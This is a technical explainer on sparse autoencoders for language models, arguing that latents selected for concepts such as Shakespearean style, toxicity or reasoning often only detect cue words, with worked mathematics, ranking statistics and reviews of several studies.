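# Word-Detecting Latents Mistaken for Concept Features in Sparse Autoencoders

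## How sparse autoencoder latents are used to detect concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a large language model. That activity is a long list of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero or close to it. Some latents respond to things a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or mistakes in computer code, so someone who wants to detect toxic language or a style of writing can look for a latent that responds to it.

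The latents this search finds may detect something narrower than they appear to. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on lines of Shakespeare and modern versions of the same lines, then ranked latents by how well each one alone distinguished the two. The third-ranked latent did so reasonably well by firing on words like "shall", which are far more common in the originals. It fires on "Tell him he shall not speak with me". It would presumably also fire on a lease that says the tenant shall pay on the first of the month, but not on Shakespeare's "If music be the food of love, play on".

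### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens of a text pass through a stack of blocks, also called layers. Some models have 30 blocks or fewer and others 80 or more, according to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026). Each block contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Each token has a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, that passes from block to block, and both parts add their results to it. This vector is called the residual stream, and its value after a given block is the token's activation at that layer.

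Attention in these models lets a token's vector draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the activation at "shall" in "He shall enlarge him" holds information about "He" and "shall" but not about "enlarge". By the end of a long passage, a token's vector can hold a good deal of information about the earlier text, so a latent can in principle respond to a style or a topic even though the autoencoder reads one token's vector at a time.

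An autoencoder's depth in the model also matters, because early blocks mostly hold information about the words themselves, while more abstract information appears in the middle and later ones. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues measured how much of each latent's total activation fell on its 30 strongest tokens. In Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, that share was lower in the middle layers than in the early or late layers, so middle-layer latents depended less on particular words. According to their listed settings, Härle and colleagues placed their Shakespeare autoencoder after the third of Llama3-8B's 32 blocks and their toxicity autoencoder after the eleventh. A latent for a single word is less surprising at block three than it would be halfway through the model.

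### The encoder, the decoder and the sparsity rule

Write $x$ for one token's activation, a vector of length $d$. The encoder computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where $f$ holds the values of $m$ latents and $m$ is larger than $d$. Härle and colleagues used 24,576 latents, six times the length of the model's own vectors. Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction, and a latent's value grows as $x$ points further along its direction. The function $\sigma$ then removes negative or small values. The decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from what is left:

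$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the column of the decoder matrix for latent $i$, so the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of a few fixed directions, one for each active latent.

Training adjusts both matrices to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. With more latents than dimensions this would be easy, and useless, because the network could copy its input in any number of meaningless ways. A sparsity rule closes off that route. The older rule is an L1 penalty, a charge on the sum of the latents' values, as in the loss that He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, give:

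$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between lower reconstruction error and a smaller sparsity penalty. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), an Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet, multiplied each latent's value by the length of its decoder column before summing the penalty. Otherwise, training could have lowered the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the columns to compensate, without changing anything else.

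The other common rule, top-k, keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so one token can use more latents than another.

Sparsity varies widely. Templeton and colleagues had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token, out of between 1 million and 34 million. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allowed an average of 128 active latents out of 65,536, or one in 512. Härle and colleagues kept 2,048 out of 24,576, or one in 12.

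The training objective doesn't refer to concepts such as Shakespeare or toxicity, so a latent has no name when training ends and someone has to label it. Many papers obscure this slightly by using "feature" for both the latents and the concepts a model works with. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" for a concept the model actually operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode such a concept.

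### From token values to one score per text

A latent has a value at every token, but labels usually apply to whole texts, so researchers have to reduce each text's values to one. This step is called pooling. Suppose a latent has the value 4 at "shall" and 0 at the other nine tokens of a line. The maximum over tokens is 4, the mean is 0.4, and the value at the last token is 0.

The maximum is the usual choice for finding a concept's latent. Ma and colleagues use it because it keeps the most salient activation and depends less on text length or repeated occurrences of one cue. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to turn each document into a single list of latent values. The maximum also favors word-detecting latents more than other rules do, since one occurrence of the word anywhere in the text gives the latent its full score.

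Averaging a latent's activations across all tokens reduces the effect of a single occurrence, but it also dilutes a real signal that appears at only a few tokens. The argument for using the last token is that it alone can draw on the entire text. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses latents to choose training examples for language models, reports that the last token did slightly better than the mean, with combined benchmark scores of 4.18 and 3.68 per cent respectively.

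Hazenoot and colleagues compared the three rules on sentences about environmental, social and governance matters. They pooled the model's activations directly and trained a linear classifier on them, so the results apply to latents only by analogy. Last-token pooling did best on the environmental sentences, and the maximum did best on the social and governance sentences. They also built paragraphs of ten sentences and varied how many were about the concept. With the mean, the rank correlation between the score and the number of sentences about the concept was 0.82 to 0.93 across four models and three topics. For Llama-3.1-8B on environmental text, it was 0.90 with the mean and 0.70 with the last token. The maximum seems the natural rule for detecting whether a concept occurs at all, and the mean for measuring how much of a text is about it.

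### How people attach a meaning to a latent

The simplest way to work out what a latent detects is to read text that activates it. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the 20 texts that activate a latent most strongly, with the active tokens highlighted, and a reader guesses what the texts have in common. People cannot do this for millions of latents, so a language model now usually makes the guess.

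Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline of this kind. They record the latents' values over ten million tokens of text. For each latent, they show a language model 40 passages in which it fires and ask for a short explanation. They then give the explanation to a scoring model and test whether it can distinguish further passages that activate the latent from passages that do not. The choice of examples varies between groups. Jiang and colleagues show ten random phrases that activate the latent and ten that do not. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, describe two common methods that show only the top five or the top 20 examples.

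These choices affect the label. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from the top examples alone tend to be specific and fit those examples, but miss much of what else activates the latent. Sampling from the whole range of activation strengths can produce explanations too broad to be useful. They also used passages of only 32 tokens, and they expect the method to do badly on latents that respond to patterns across longer text, which could well include latents for a style.

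An explanation can also sound plausible but be wrong. He and colleagues describe a latent in the model Gemma 2 9B that Neuronpedia, a public site for such explanations, labels as coding syntax related to web development. A text written to fit that label did not activate the latent. Their own explanation named the Dart programming language and its core library, and a text written to fit it activated the latent at 135.5, well above the previously recorded maximum of 80.6. One remedy is to treat the first explanation as a guess. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose competing explanations and test them with targeted prompts, which produced better explanations than writing them in one go.

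Contrastive selection starts with the concept. The researcher collects texts that have it and texts that do not, then picks the latents whose scores differ most between the two sets. Ma and colleagues chose their candidates for "reasoning" this way, taking the top 100 latents from each autoencoder. Jiang and colleagues compare the share of documents in each set in which a latent fires. They tested this on sets of answers written in different, known tones, and the leading latents often matched the tone. But for an "organized" tone, one leading latent had the label "Q/A transition points in educational content", which describes a layout that organized answers happen to use.

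Someone who starts from a latent's top-activating examples at least sees the words it fires on. In contrastive selection, the label comes from the dataset, so a latent can be labeled "Shakespearean style" before anyone has checked which tokens activate it.

### Concept latents and lexical proxies

Ma and colleagues set three requirements for calling a latent a "reasoning feature", and the same requirements work for other concepts. The latent must fire reliably on text that has the concept and much less on text that lacks it. It must not fire on text that contains only the concept's typical words. It must also keep firing on paraphrases that preserve the concept.

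A latent that meets all three requirements is a concept latent. A lexical proxy meets only the first, and only on data where the concept and its cue words occur together. Cue words are words that are much more frequent in texts that have the concept than in the comparison texts. Testing the second requirement takes cue-only text, which has a cue word without the concept, and testing the third takes cue-free text, which has the concept without any of its cue words. Wang and colleagues illustrate both with backtracking, which is when a writer abandons one plan for another while reasoning. "Please wait by the entrance" is cue-only text because it contains the cue word "wait" but no backtracking, while "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" is cue-free text because it backtracks without using a cue word.

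For Shakespearean style, the two kinds of latent should behave as follows:

| Text | Concept latent for the style | Lexical proxy for "shall" |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell him he shall not speak with me" | fires | fires |
| "The tenant shall pay on the first of the month" (cue-only) | silent | fires |
| "If music be the food of love, play on" (cue-free) | silent would be an error; it fires | silent |
| A modern sentence without "shall" | silent | silent |

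Only the two middle rows separate them, and a dataset with few texts of those kinds will give both latents similar scores.

A latent can fall between detecting a single word and detecting a concept. After surveying thousands of latents by hand, Boggust and colleagues sorted the patterns they found into exact strings ("color"), forms of one word ("color", "colors", "coloring") and words with related meanings ("red", "blue"). Any of these patterns may also depend on context. A latent for archaic verbs would be broader than one for "shall" but narrower than one for Shakespeare's style.

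Some latents do appear to detect concepts. Templeton and colleagues found one that fired on a misspelt variable name in Python code, and they ran checks similar to those in the second and third requirements. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on a division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Their Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on descriptions of the bridge in several other languages. However, these cases are hand-picked, and the researchers say they had trouble measuring how reliably a latent fires on all text that fits its description, partly because it is hard to generate such text without bias.

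Wang and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 latents from a standard autoencoder and examined ten strongly activating passages for each. A latent passed if at least six of its ten passages shared a stable meaning or function that no simple surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 17.2 per cent passed. The test did not involve rewording the passages.

The difference matters when a latent serves as a monitor, a program that raises an alarm whenever the latent's score on new text passes a threshold. Words in new text may not go with the same concepts as they did in the labelled examples. Hazenoot and colleagues note that a sentence containing the keyword "green" may be about a traffic light and not the environment, and a monitor built on that word would raise a false alarm. A monitor can also miss text it should catch, which can be worse. In the toxicity data of Härle and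 colleagues, the second-best latent fired only on derogatory terms such as swear words. One of their sentences reports a man shouting a death threat that contains a swear word. Without the swear word, the threat would be just as serious, but the latent would not fire.

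## Why training produces latents for single words

Autoencoders learn latents that detect single words, even though the training objective doesn't specify them. This happens because words recur constantly and because a single active latent can represent one fixed direction, which helps satisfy the sparsity rule.

### Common words account for much of the error

Wang and colleagues trained their standard autoencoder on a loss averaged over tokens, with every position in the text weighted equally. A word that fills one position in a hundred therefore supplies one per cent of the terms in that average. A latent that reduces the error at that word lowers the loss each time the word occurs, whatever the passage is about.

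Short sequences of tokens recur far more often than any particular long-range pattern, and Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue in *Tokenized SAEs* that this imbalance explains much of what autoencoders learn. In a large collection of web pages, many short sequences were over a million times more common than an arbitrary sequence. In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 blocks, they found that the last three tokens usually give a good approximation of an activation, even in deep layers.

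Dooms and Wilhelm fed this model single tokens with no context to see what its public autoencoders had learned. Reconstruction error was lower for tokens that were more common in web text. At layer 8, 76 per cent of the latents fired on at least one single token. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of latents reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70 per cent reconstruct common pairs. These figures are probably upper bounds on the share of pure word detectors, because a latent that fires on a single token may also respond to context. A minority of layer-8 latents responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these looked more semantic on inspection.

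More direct evidence comes from changing the autoencoder. Dooms and Wilhelm added a table with one vector per token, which supplies the token's usual activation, so the latents only have to account for the rest. Fewer than 5 per cent of latents then responded to any single token. One would expect this drop if training produces word latents because they help reconstruct common tokens.

### Word latents in untrained models

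Word latents can form in a model that has not learned language. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. Such a model cannot predict text, but it still gives every occurrence of a word the same starting vector, and the residual stream carries traces of that vector through the blocks.

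A pipeline based on that of Paulo and colleagues explained and scored 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. In many settings, especially with the larger Pythia models, the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones.

The latents in the random and trained models differed in how widely their activation spread over distinct tokens. The researchers measured this spread using entropy, which is zero for a latent that fires on only one token. Entropy was generally lower in the random models and did not rise with depth, while in the trained models it rose from layer to layer. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

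One latent from layer 24 of a random model fired on the word "tasks" both on a page about cryptocurrency rewards and in a sentence about mitochondria. Its automatic explanation described nouns for responsibilities or jobs, often in a professional setting. Anyone who read only the explanation could easily mistake the latent for one that represents the concept of work.

As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, and the explanations then scored near chance. So these latents seem to depend on each word having a consistent vector. Their entropy results suggest that autoencoders do find something more in trained models, and they do not claim otherwise.

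### A cue direction and the variation around it

Frequency explains why there are latents for words, but a concept can be common too. Ma and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why a sparsity rule may keep the word and lose the concept. They write an activation from reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The unit vector $v_1$ is the cue direction, for example the direction that the word "wait" adds to the activation, and $a$ is the size of the cue's contribution. The random vector $g$ represents everything that changes when people express the same reasoning in different words. It varies over $k-1$ directions at right angles to the cue and to each other. Each of its coordinates is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $1/(k-1)$, so its average squared length is 1 for any number of directions. Scaled by $b$, the variation has an average squared length, or energy, of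 $b^2$.

The decoder $W$ in this model has one column for each of the $k$ directions, so without a sparsity rule it could rebuild $h$ perfectly. With an L1 penalty, the code $z$ minimizes

$$\|h - Wz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

Because the columns are perpendicular, this splits into a separate problem for each coordinate. If $x$ is the activation's coordinate along one column, the best $z$ minimizes $(x-z)^2 + \lambda|z|$. Take $x$ to be positive. For positive $z$, the derivative is $2(z-x)+\lambda$, which is zero at $z = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ is below $\lambda/2$, that solution would be negative, and the best choice is $z=0$. Negative coordinates behave the same way in mirror image, which gives the soft threshold:

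$$z = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\max(|x| - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

The cue's coordinate is $a$, so the code keeps $a - \lambda/2$ of it whenever $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. This loss of $\lambda/2$ does not depend on $k$. Each coordinate of the variation has the same threshold but a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. When the variation is spread over enough directions, nearly all of its coordinates fall below the threshold and become zero in the code.

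The theorem of Ma and colleagues puts a ceiling on the energy that the code recovers from the variation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $u$ is the threshold divided by the typical size of a coordinate. For $\lambda/b = 0.5$, the numbers are as follows:

| Directions of variation, $k-1$ | $u$ | Coordinates above the threshold, on average | Ceiling on recovered energy | Exact recovered energy |
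|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 5.1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 2 | 2.9 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The last column comes from an exact expression in their proof and shows that the ceiling is quite loose. For comparison, if the cue has as much energy as all the variation together ($a = b$), the code keeps three quarters of the cue's length and 56 per cent of its energy in every row.

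Under the soft threshold, a latent for a coordinate of size $x$ lowers the loss by $(x-\lambda/2)^2$ each time it fires. If the coordinate is present at a share $p$ of tokens, the latent lowers the average loss by $p\,(x-\lambda/2)^2$. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, a word has $x = 1$ at one token in 1,000, and a concept has $x = 0.3$ at one token in 100. The two latents would lower the average loss by about the same amount without the penalty, but with it the word's latent lowers the loss over 20 times as much, although the concept is ten times as common.

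### When the sparsity argument fails

The argument is weaker for autoencoders that use top-k with a generous limit. Ma and colleagues prove that keeping the $K$ largest coordinates recovers at most this share of the variation's energy:

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\left(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\right)$$

This restriction matters only when $K$ is far smaller than $k$. The Shakespeare autoencoder of Härle and colleagues kept 2,048 latents and read activations with 4,096 dimensions. Even if the variation filled all of those dimensions evenly, the largest 2,048 coordinates would hold about 93 per cent of its energy. The theorem therefore does little to explain the autoencoder's "shall" latent. The word's frequency and the early layer seem more likely causes.

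The model also omits much of real training. It assumes that the decoder already has the right directions, that they are perpendicular, and that the code is the best possible one, whereas a real autoencoder must learn its directions and computes its code in a single step. It further makes the strong assumption that the variation is spread evenly, so a latent for one direction within it is no more useful than a latent for any other. Real paraphrases probably cluster, and a latent could represent a common cluster. Ma and colleagues use the theorem only to motivate their experiments, in which they insert words into unrelated text and reword passages.

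The most important exception is a concept that lies along one direction. In the model, reasoning is variation with no stable direction apart from the cue's. If every way of expressing a concept shares a direction, the soft threshold shrinks the coordinate along that direction by $\lambda/2$, as it does the cue's, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a word latent instead.

Only some concepts seem to be like this. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that truth lies along one direction, that days of the week form a circle in a plane, and that refusing a request involves several directions. They also argue that each sparsity rule suits a particular arrangement of concepts. Top-k uses the same number of latents on every input, so it works poorly when some concepts need more dimensions than others. ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, can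 vary the number but needs a flat boundary between a concept and everything else. So the theorem may well apply to reasoning and not to toxicity, or the other way round, and each concept has to be measured to find out.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Even when a concept has its own direction, latents for particular words can fire in place of the concept's latent in some cases. A small autoencoder may have one latent that responds to mathematics in general, while a larger one may have separate latents for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a simple example in an autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fired on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". This kind of splitting does little harm, since the two latents together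 still cover the general pattern.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains but stops firing on some cases, and a more specific latent fires on them instead. Suppose an activation contains two perpendicular directions of size 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word "short". Two separate latents would reconstruct it at a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent whose decoder column points midway between the two directions reconstructs it just as well with the value $\sqrt{2}$, at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Under top-k, it also uses one of the k places instead of two. Since "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can leave the general latent off whenever that word appears without making the reconstruction worse.

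Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general feature, the latent for the general feature did not activate wherever the specific one was present.

The same thing happened in the autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Its "starts with S" latent reached an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for that word fired instead. This latent's column pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's column did, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its column, deleting the latent no longer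 had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

Researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active latents per token. Dooms and Wilhelm found a related trend in GPT-2 small, where each latent responded to a smaller set of tokens in larger autoencoders. Adding latents therefore does not by itself favor general ones.

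In a toxicity monitor, a latent for a swear word could similarly absorb part of a general toxicity direction, and the general latent would then not fire on some of the most blatant words. The parallel is imperfect because "short" starts with S in every context, whereas friends swear at each other without hostility and leases are full of "shall". In such cases, switching off the general latent at the word would cause errors, so absorption should be weaker unless the word's latent also depends on context.

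### Which words get a latent, and in which layers

Ma and colleagues also report token concentration, the share of activation on a latent's 30 strongest tokens, for their top 100 "reasoning" latents. They used one dataset of hard mathematics problems and another of general questions, both with worked reasoning. The means for two Gemma 3 models were:

| Model | Layer | Mathematics problems | General questions |
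|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 17 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Within this range of layers, the dataset made more difference than the depth. At layer 22 of the larger model, 30 of the 100 latents chosen on mathematics had over half their activation on 30 tokens, compared with 73 of those chosen on general questions. Picking a middle layer reduces the number of word-bound latents in the top ranks but does not eliminate them.

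The evidence on late layers is mixed. Concentration rose again towards the last layers of Gemma-3-4B, while Heap and colleagues found that latents in trained Pythia models kept spreading over more tokens with depth. They studied different models and looked at only each latent's strongest examples, so the two results need not conflict. In both, latents in early layers were more tied to particular words than those in middle layers.

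Estimates of how common word latents are depend heavily on the definition. Dooms and Wilhelm reached 35 to 45 per cent. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same family of autoencoders but used a stricter definition in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They counted a latent as single-token only if its strongest activation clearly exceeded the next and at least 60 per cent of its top 20 tokens were forms of one complete word. In GPT-2 small, only 364 of 294,912 latents qualified, and 91 per cent of those were in the first layer.

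Cho and colleagues report that Gemma models spread their single-token latents across many layers instead. That contrast is less certain because the Gemma counts come from a different method. This method compares decoder columns with the vectors for individual words and selects at most about one per cent of the latents in each layer, so it was likely to find a fairly even spread.

Their GPT-2 results also complicate the frequency argument, because the most common words don't have the most latents. In the first layer, the 1,000 most common tokens accounted for only 5.7 per cent of single-token latents, compared with 20.4 per cent of other latents. Words ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 accounted for 66.5 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent of the others. The researchers suggest that these words are common enough to get their own latents, while the model handles function words such as "of"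 more through context. Many cue words for a style or for toxicity plausibly fall in that middle range.

### Deleting a word's latent

A latent could detect a word even if the language model doesn't use the latent's direction. To test whether the model uses it, Cho and colleagues subtracted the latent's contribution from the activation wherever it fired, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in the word's logit, the raw score the model gives it as a possible next token. They did the same with other latents of similar strength as controls.

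Deleting single-token latents lowered the word's logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layer tests across five models and three families of autoencoders. Many of the effects were small. The median change was −0.0024 for one set of autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and −0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B. Deletions in early layers mostly disrupted later layers, while deletions in late layers changed the output directly.

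In top-k autoencoders at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, the average drop in the logit was 0.036 with a limit of 100 active latents and 0.152 with a limit of 25. A tighter limit seems to force more of a word's signal into one latent, in line with the theory. But JumpReLU autoencoders, which use a separate threshold for each latent, showed no such trend.

Cho and colleagues also compared latents for the same word in two autoencoder families on Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope and BatchTopK. For each latent, they counted the later layers that deleting it disrupted, and they treated two latents as agreeing if their counts differed by at most two. Agreement was 93 per cent for code and mathematics tokens but only 29 per cent for function words, based on 85 pairs covering 21 words. Both families had a latent for the word in every pair, so the families differed in the effect of deleting it. The words counted as function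 words included "al", as in "et al." Deleting its latent at layer 22 lowered the logit by 0.38 in one family and by 2.72 in the other. The effect of deleting a latent for "shall" from one autoencoder may therefore be a poor guide to the effect in another, even when both latents fire on the same word.

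## Why labelled data make a word look like a concept

Contrastive selection does not account for what makes a latent fire, so a latent that detects only one word can rank near the top if that word is much more common in one of the two labelled sets. Its rank depends on how often the word occurs in each set, the ranking statistic, and the length of the texts.

### Statistics for ranking latents

After pooling, each latent has one value per text. The simplest statistic is the mean difference, $\bar a_1 - \bar a_0$, where $\bar a_1$ is the latent's mean over texts with the concept and $\bar a_0$ is its mean over texts without it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) ranks latents by the absolute value of this difference, so latents that fire less when the concept is present can also rank highly. The paper's best latent for recognizing male historical figures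 fires on references to women.

The mean difference depends on the scale of a latent's values. Suppose one latent has the value 50 on 12 per cent of the texts with the concept and on 1 per cent of the others, and is zero elsewhere. Its mean difference is 5.5. Another latent has the value 5 on 55 per cent and 3 per cent of the texts. Its mean difference is only 2.6, although it separates the sets far better. Cohen's d corrects for scale by dividing by the spread within the sets:

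$$d = \frac{\bar a_1 - \bar a_0}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{(n_1-1)\,s_1^2 + (n_0-1)\,s_0^2}{n_1+n_0-2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of texts in each set, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Ma and colleagues ranked "reasoning" latents mainly by Cohen's d. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applied it to all 24,576 latents of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small to find those that behave differently when the model fails a task.

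AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a latent has a higher value on a random text with the concept than on a random text without it, counting a tie as half. A useless latent scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUC requires no threshold and doesn't depend on the latent's scale.

Other methods consider only whether a latent fires. Ma and colleagues also tried a frequency ratio, which divides the share of concept texts that activate the latent by the share of other texts that do, after adding 0.01 to both. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the latent fired reduces uncertainty about the label.

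Härle and colleagues took the latent at the root of a decision tree. A decision tree classifies texts through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the first, called the root split, is whether one latent's value exceeds a threshold. The training procedure chooses the latent and threshold that minimize the average Gini impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by group size. If a share $q$ of the texts in a group have the concept, the group's impurity is $2q(1-q)$, which is zero when all the texts have the same label and 0.5 when the labels are evenly mixed.

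### The score of a perfect word detector

Suppose a latent fires whenever a text contains a certain word and never otherwise. Let $p_1$ be the share of texts with the concept that contain the word, and $p_0$ the share of texts without the concept that contain it. If firing counts as a prediction that the concept is present, the latent is right on a share $p_1$ of the first set and $1-p_0$ of the second. The average of these two shares is its balanced accuracy:

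$$\frac{p_1 + (1-p_0)}{2} = \frac{1 + p_1 - p_0}{2}$$

The AUC is also $(1+p_1-p_0)/2$. In a random pair of one text with the concept and one without, the concept text has the higher value with probability $p_1(1-p_0)$, and the two texts tie with probability $p_1p_0 + (1-p_1)(1-p_0)$. AUC counts each tie as half, so it equals the first probability plus half the second.

In one invented example, a word occurs in 12 per cent of Shakespeare's original lines and 1 per cent of the modern translations, so its detector scores 55.5 per cent, hardly better than guessing. In another, a profanity detector fires on 55 per cent of toxic texts and 3 per cent of harmless ones, so it scores 76 per cent. The table adds a third invented word with the same 11-point gap as the first, and assumes the two sets are the same size.

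| Share of texts with the word (concept / no concept) | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's d | Frequency ratio | Reduction in Gini impurity from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% / 1% | 55.5% | 0.46 | 6.5 | 0.025 |
| 56% / 45% | 55.5% | 0.22 | 1.2 | 0.006 |
| 55% / 3% | 76% | 1.40 | 14 | 0.164 |

The first two words have the same balanced accuracy, but the rarer one does much better on every other statistic because it hardly ever occurs in the comparison texts. Its Gini reduction is four times as large. Root splits therefore favor uncommon words that occur almost exclusively in one set, such as an archaic word when Shakespeare is compared with modern English.

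Latents are often selected on modest scores that a detector of a single word could easily reach. Ma and colleagues required a Cohen's d of at least 0.3 and an AUC of at least 0.6. When they ranked latents by AUC in one layer of Gemma-3-4B, the selected latents had a mean AUC of 0.667 and a mean d of 0.83. A perfect detector of a word found in 40 per cent of the reasoning passages and 7 per cent of the others would have an AUC of 0.665 and a d of 0.84. The scores therefore could not rule out that the selected latents were word detectors, though this doesn't show that they were.

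The choice of data seems to matter more than the choice of statistic. Selecting latents by Cohen's d, AUC or the frequency ratio gave largely the same list in that layer, partly because Ma and colleagues applied the same minimum thresholds each time. But when they kept the autoencoder and changed the reasoning dataset, the two lists of 100 latents had only 11 to 32 in common. If both lists consisted of latents for reasoning in general, they would probably overlap more. Differences in vocabulary could explain the small overlap, though the two datasets may also contain different kinds of reasoning.

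### Combining words and lengthening texts

Several weak word detectors can make a fairly good classifier. If ten words occur independently, each in 12 per cent of originals and 1 per cent of translations, then at least one of them occurs in 72 per cent of originals ($1-0.88^{10}$) and 9.6 per cent of translations ($1-0.99^{10}$). A classifier that fires on any of the ten has a balanced accuracy of about 81 per cent, although none of its latents detects a style.

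Removing one of these latents changes very little. The next-best latent still scores 55.5 per cent alone, and the remaining nine together score 80 per cent. Härle and colleagues found that accuracy barely fell when they removed the best latent from a standard autoencoder, which could mean that the concept is spread over many latents or that many words go with the label. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers improved on almost every task when given more latents. Real cue words tend to occur together, as "thou" and "thy" do, so combining ten of their latents would usually raise accuracy less than in this example.

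Length also matters when the pooling rule is the maximum, because a longer text has more chances to contain the word. Suppose a word makes up 1 per cent of the tokens in one set and 0.1 per cent in the other, and each token is independent of the rest:

| Length of each text | Texts with the concept that contain the word | Texts without the concept that contain it | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
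| 12 tokens | 11% | 1% | 55% |
| 100 tokens | 63% | 10% | 77% |
| 1,000 tokens | nearly 100% | 63% | 68% |

The same latent looks useless on single lines but fairly accurate on paragraphs. Its accuracy falls again on longer texts, because most texts in both sets then contain the word. Two studies of the same concept could therefore disagree about a latent only because one used lines and the other used paragraphs.

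### Why test data and significance tests don't catch the problem

Researchers usually check a selected latent on texts they didn't use to select it. This catches latents that matched the labels by chance, but a cue word is normally just as informative in the held-out texts because they come from the same source.

The invented profanity detector would keep its balanced accuracy of 76 per cent on any number of new texts from its own dataset. But suppose 10 per cent of the toxic texts and 40 per cent of the harmless ones in another dataset contain swearing, as might happen if it mixed politely worded threats with chats between friends. The detector's balanced accuracy there would be $(1+0.10-0.40)/2$, or 35 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The latent would still detect swearing perfectly, but swearing would be more common in the harmless texts than in the toxic ones.

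Significance tests have the same limitation. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* corrects its p-values for having tested 24,576 latents, and Ma and colleagues made a similar correction. This is worth doing because if that many latents fired at random and independently on half of all texts, the best would score about 64 per cent by luck on 100 texts of each kind, and about 55 per cent on 1,000 of each. But the difference between 12 per cent and 1 per cent is real, at about ten standard errors with 1,000 texts in each set, so the word's latent passes any reasonable correction.

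A latent can also predict a label because its direction happens to line up with a difference between the labelled sets. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which core parts kept their random starting values. The best single latent from the partly random versions classified concepts such as sentiment about as accurately as the best one from a trained autoencoder. The paper attributes this to chance matches among tens of thousands of latents.

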